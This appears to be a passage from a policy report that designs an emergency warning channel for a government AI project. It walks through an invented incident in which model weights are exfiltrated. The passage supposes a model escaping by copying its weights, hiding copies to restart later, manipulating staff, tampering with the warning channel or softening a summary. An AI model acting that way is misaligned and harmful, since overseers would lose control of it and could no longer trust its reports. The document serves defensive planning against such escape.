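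The duty official is a senior government official outside the project's chain of command, with written authority to decide that night. Calling the official and the two substitutes one after another usually avoids waking two of them and adds little delay. If each misses one call in five, unanswered first calls add an average of 0.6 minutes per warning (0.2 × 3 minutes) and unanswered second calls add 0.12 (0.04 × 3 minutes), or about 43 seconds in total. All three would fail to answer less than 1 percent of the time. In that case, every step staff have already taken stays in force until someone with authority ends it.

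### Minute 0 to minute 15

In this invented incident, the model's weights take up one terabyte, and the project has limited its outside connection to 1 gigabit per second.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (3:00 a.m.) | The amount of weight data sent to one unknown address reaches 50 gigabytes. Network equipment blocks the address and sounds an alarm at the duty engineer's console and the watch center. |
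| 1 | The transfer starts again, spread over 40 new addresses. |
| 2 | The engineer turns a switch that disconnects the training network from the outside. |
| 3 | The engineer lifts the direct phone and says "RED". A watch officer answers, repeats the word and gives a name. |
| 4 | The engineer reads out the five lines. The watch officer types them exactly as spoken and sends them to all four addressees. |
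| 5 | The pause contact answers and pauses the training run at the engineer's request. |
| 6 | The duty official hasn't answered within three minutes, so the watch officer calls the first substitute. |
| 7 | The security analyst checks a separate record of outgoing traffic. It shows the same transfer, and no backup was due. |
| 8 | The substitute answers and hears the five lines. |
| 9 | The substitute explains the danger and the pending decision in their own words. |
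| 10–12 | The substitute hears three prepared options and chooses one. |
| 13 | The watch officer passes the resulting request to the government's cyber duty desk. |
| 15 | The watch officer sends a follow-up: 57.5 gigabytes have left, the cause is unknown, and the next report will come at 3:30. |

At minute 4, the engineer had filled in the template like this:

1. RED, 3:00.
2. Duty engineer, main hall, extension 4417.
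3. Weight files going to about 40 outside addresses. None is ours.
4. I cut the outside connection at 3:02. The model is still running.
5. My guess is theft or escape, not a backup. Decide by 3:15 whether to have the outside servers frozen.

The 50-word message takes about 20 seconds to read aloud. In a secret program, the engineer might have to stop after the second line and wait for a cleared official to call back.

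The escalation time is nine minutes, because the substitute shows at minute 9 that they have understood the warning. Most of the improvement over the original four hours comes from the alarm, the preset triggers and the absence of an approval step. The nine minutes don't include the 6 minutes and 40 seconds before the alarm, when the first 50 gigabytes were leaving. A limit below 50 gigabytes would catch a theft sooner but would also block more ordinary transfers.

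The engineer's switch affected the outcome more than the official's decision. About 6 percent of the weights got out, which is probably too little to run the model. If the engineer had needed the official's permission and the connection had stayed open until minute 12, about 13 percent would have gotten out. On a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the figure would have been almost 88 percent.

An official woken at 3 a.m. with a technical warning probably could not judge in three minutes what the model had done and why. Four two-hour exercises in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) give some idea of the difficulty. Participants played the President's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They argued over whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, because the right responses seemed incompatible. If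 China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

The participants also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised, and they wished that somebody had written a response plan beforehand. The illustrative channel puts only decisions of this kind to the official. The three options on the prepared card are:

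- **A.** Keep the site disconnected and meet at 7 a.m.
- **B.** Do A, and ask the companies that host the outside servers to disconnect and preserve them.
- **C.** Do B, warn other AI sites and wake the national security adviser.

The card lists the downside of each option in one line. The substitute chooses B, which makes sense whether a spy, an employee or the model sent the files.

The exercises are limited evidence for this design. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and a fictional week passed between the two rounds. The exercises show what advisers wanted to know and have ready, but not whether a tired official would choose well in three minutes. A project would have to test that at night with its own officials.

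Option B also depends on legal powers that may not exist. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker reports that a British think tank concluded in 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found open questions about the legal authorities behind the US government's AI plans. A government can disconnect its own project, but a company that rents out servers might refuse a request made by telephone. Lawyers should find out in advance which official can order the company to comply, and that official should be on the duty list.

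### What staff can do before leaders answer

The project's board approves the following steps in writing before training starts, so nobody has to ask for permission during an incident.

| Step | Who may take it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | Network equipment, automatically | Duty engineer |
| Disconnect the training network from the outside | Any technical employee | Duty official and sender together |
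| Pause the training run | Any technical employee, through the pause contact | Duty official and sender together in the first hour, then the board |
| Cut power to the computers | Pause contact and watch officer together | Board |

Actions outside the site, such as freezing someone else's servers, always need the duty official's approval. This roughly follows Gruetzemacher, who reserves the most damaging steps for the most senior people. The most extreme of these is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which could harm billions of people. A channel like this one should never be able to trigger such a shutdown, though it might give national leaders their first reason to consider one.

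A mistaken disconnection costs little because training can continue without the outside connection, but a mistaken pause wastes computing time. Suppose the run uses 200,000 chips at $2 an hour each, so an hour of computing costs $400,000. Staff save the state of the run every 30 minutes, so an emergency stop loses up to 30 minutes of work.

- One hour of idle chips costs $400,000.
- The lost work is 15 minutes on average, or $100,000.
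- Checking and restarting the run takes another hour, or $400,000.

The total is $900,000, in line with the earlier assumption that a false alarm costs about $1 million.

Under rough assumptions, the pause is worth its cost even though the network is already off when the engineer asks for it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 5 percent chance that the files have another way out. The remaining risk is 0.5 percent. A pause helps only if the model itself is moving the files, which might be half of all cases, so it prevents a 0.25 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. That is worth $2.5 million on average, almost three times what the pause costs. If the security analyst could rule out every other route within a few minutes, the pause would no longer be worth it.

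The pauses in this table would help a rival very little, though people who see AI as a race may object to any pause. The 2 hours and 15 minutes lost in the example are about 0.1 percent of a 90-day training run, and a false alarm of that length every week would use up about 1.3 percent. A rival would gain far more time by receiving the weights.

The objection is much stronger against pauses of weeks or months, which the duty official doesn't have to decide on at 3:12 a.m. Competition has already weakened promises to make such pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. The company's 2026 rewrite replaced its earlier pause commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to Mehta. A single government project has no domestic competitor, but its leaders may still worry about foreign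 ones. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing draft agreements and diplomatic back-channels before a crisis, because when one comes, leaders will have little time and shouldn't have to negotiate from scratch. A long pause would be easier to accept if a rival government had already agreed to match it.

The channel could also depend too much on one leader, who might be asleep, refuse to believe the warning, or have a personal stake in the project. In the table, many people can therefore stop the run, but restarting it is harder. No official can restart it alone during the first hour. After that, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the technical team show the board, with evidence, that resuming is safe. The President could also order a halt, but the other safeguards don't depend on that order.

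That plan doesn't make clear whether training would resume if nobody senior was available to extend the pause after an hour. In the illustration, training stays paused. Each extra hour costs $400,000, so the project has good reason to keep its list of officials up to date.

Staff also need to know what not to do. They shouldn't delete the model, because investigators will want to examine it. Participants in the exercises by Smith and colleagues likewise wanted to capture copies of the rogue AI to study. Staff also shouldn't retrain the model to remove the behavior and then carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty fixes can reinforce bad behavior, for instance by teaching a model to deceive. They shouldn't reconnect the network just because the transfer has stopped. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI that has hidden copies of itself could start again once people relax the restrictions.

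### Keeping the model out of the channel

At minute 2, the engineer cut the training network's outside connection. If the direct phone had used the same network, this would have cut off the warning too. The phone therefore needs its own wiring and power supply.

A model with access to the channel could also interfere with it, for example by delaying a message, changing a number or sending a false all-clear, so no AI system should have an account on the watch center's terminal. The switches should be physical, as some participants in the exercises by Smith and colleagues suggested, because an AI that has taken over a computer might ignore a software command. Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker is compromised. The same principle can cover the phone, with an automatic test call every few minutes to check the line. If both the direct phone and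 the landline fail for ten minutes, the network equipment closes the outside connection until somebody repairs one of them.

The triggers also need independent data. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a threshold is useless if nobody has the data to apply it. For the incident above, the essential data is the count of outgoing bytes, so the security analyst's record has to come from network equipment outside the model's control.

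People can be a weak point too. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the pause contact away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly warns that advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions. The engineer may want to ask the model what it was doing, since a truthful answer could save hours, but they can't check the answer by 3:15, and a false one might persuade them to reconnect the network. Investigators can question an isolated copy the next day.

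An AI summary of the warning would create the same dependence in a less obvious way. It could save only part of the 20 seconds that the original takes. Officials might still want one, because many may be used to having software condense their messages and some may not know what model weights are. Even a perfectly honest summarizing system could drop the words "not a backup" or turn a guess into a fact. If the system was the model in question, or a close relative of it, it might have a reason to make the warning sound less serious.

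Using another company's model would reduce this last risk but not remove it, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The watch officer can explain an unfamiliar term in one sentence. AI could still help with the longer reports after minute 15, as long as the engineer's own words stay at the top.

The all-clear needs the most protection, because a false one would restart everything that staff had stopped. Software can imitate the engineer's voice, so the watch officer should hang up, check the fixed number in line 2 against a printed list, and call it. The sender and the duty official must then both confirm that the danger is over. This takes an extra minute or two, but the delay does very little harm because the network is already off.
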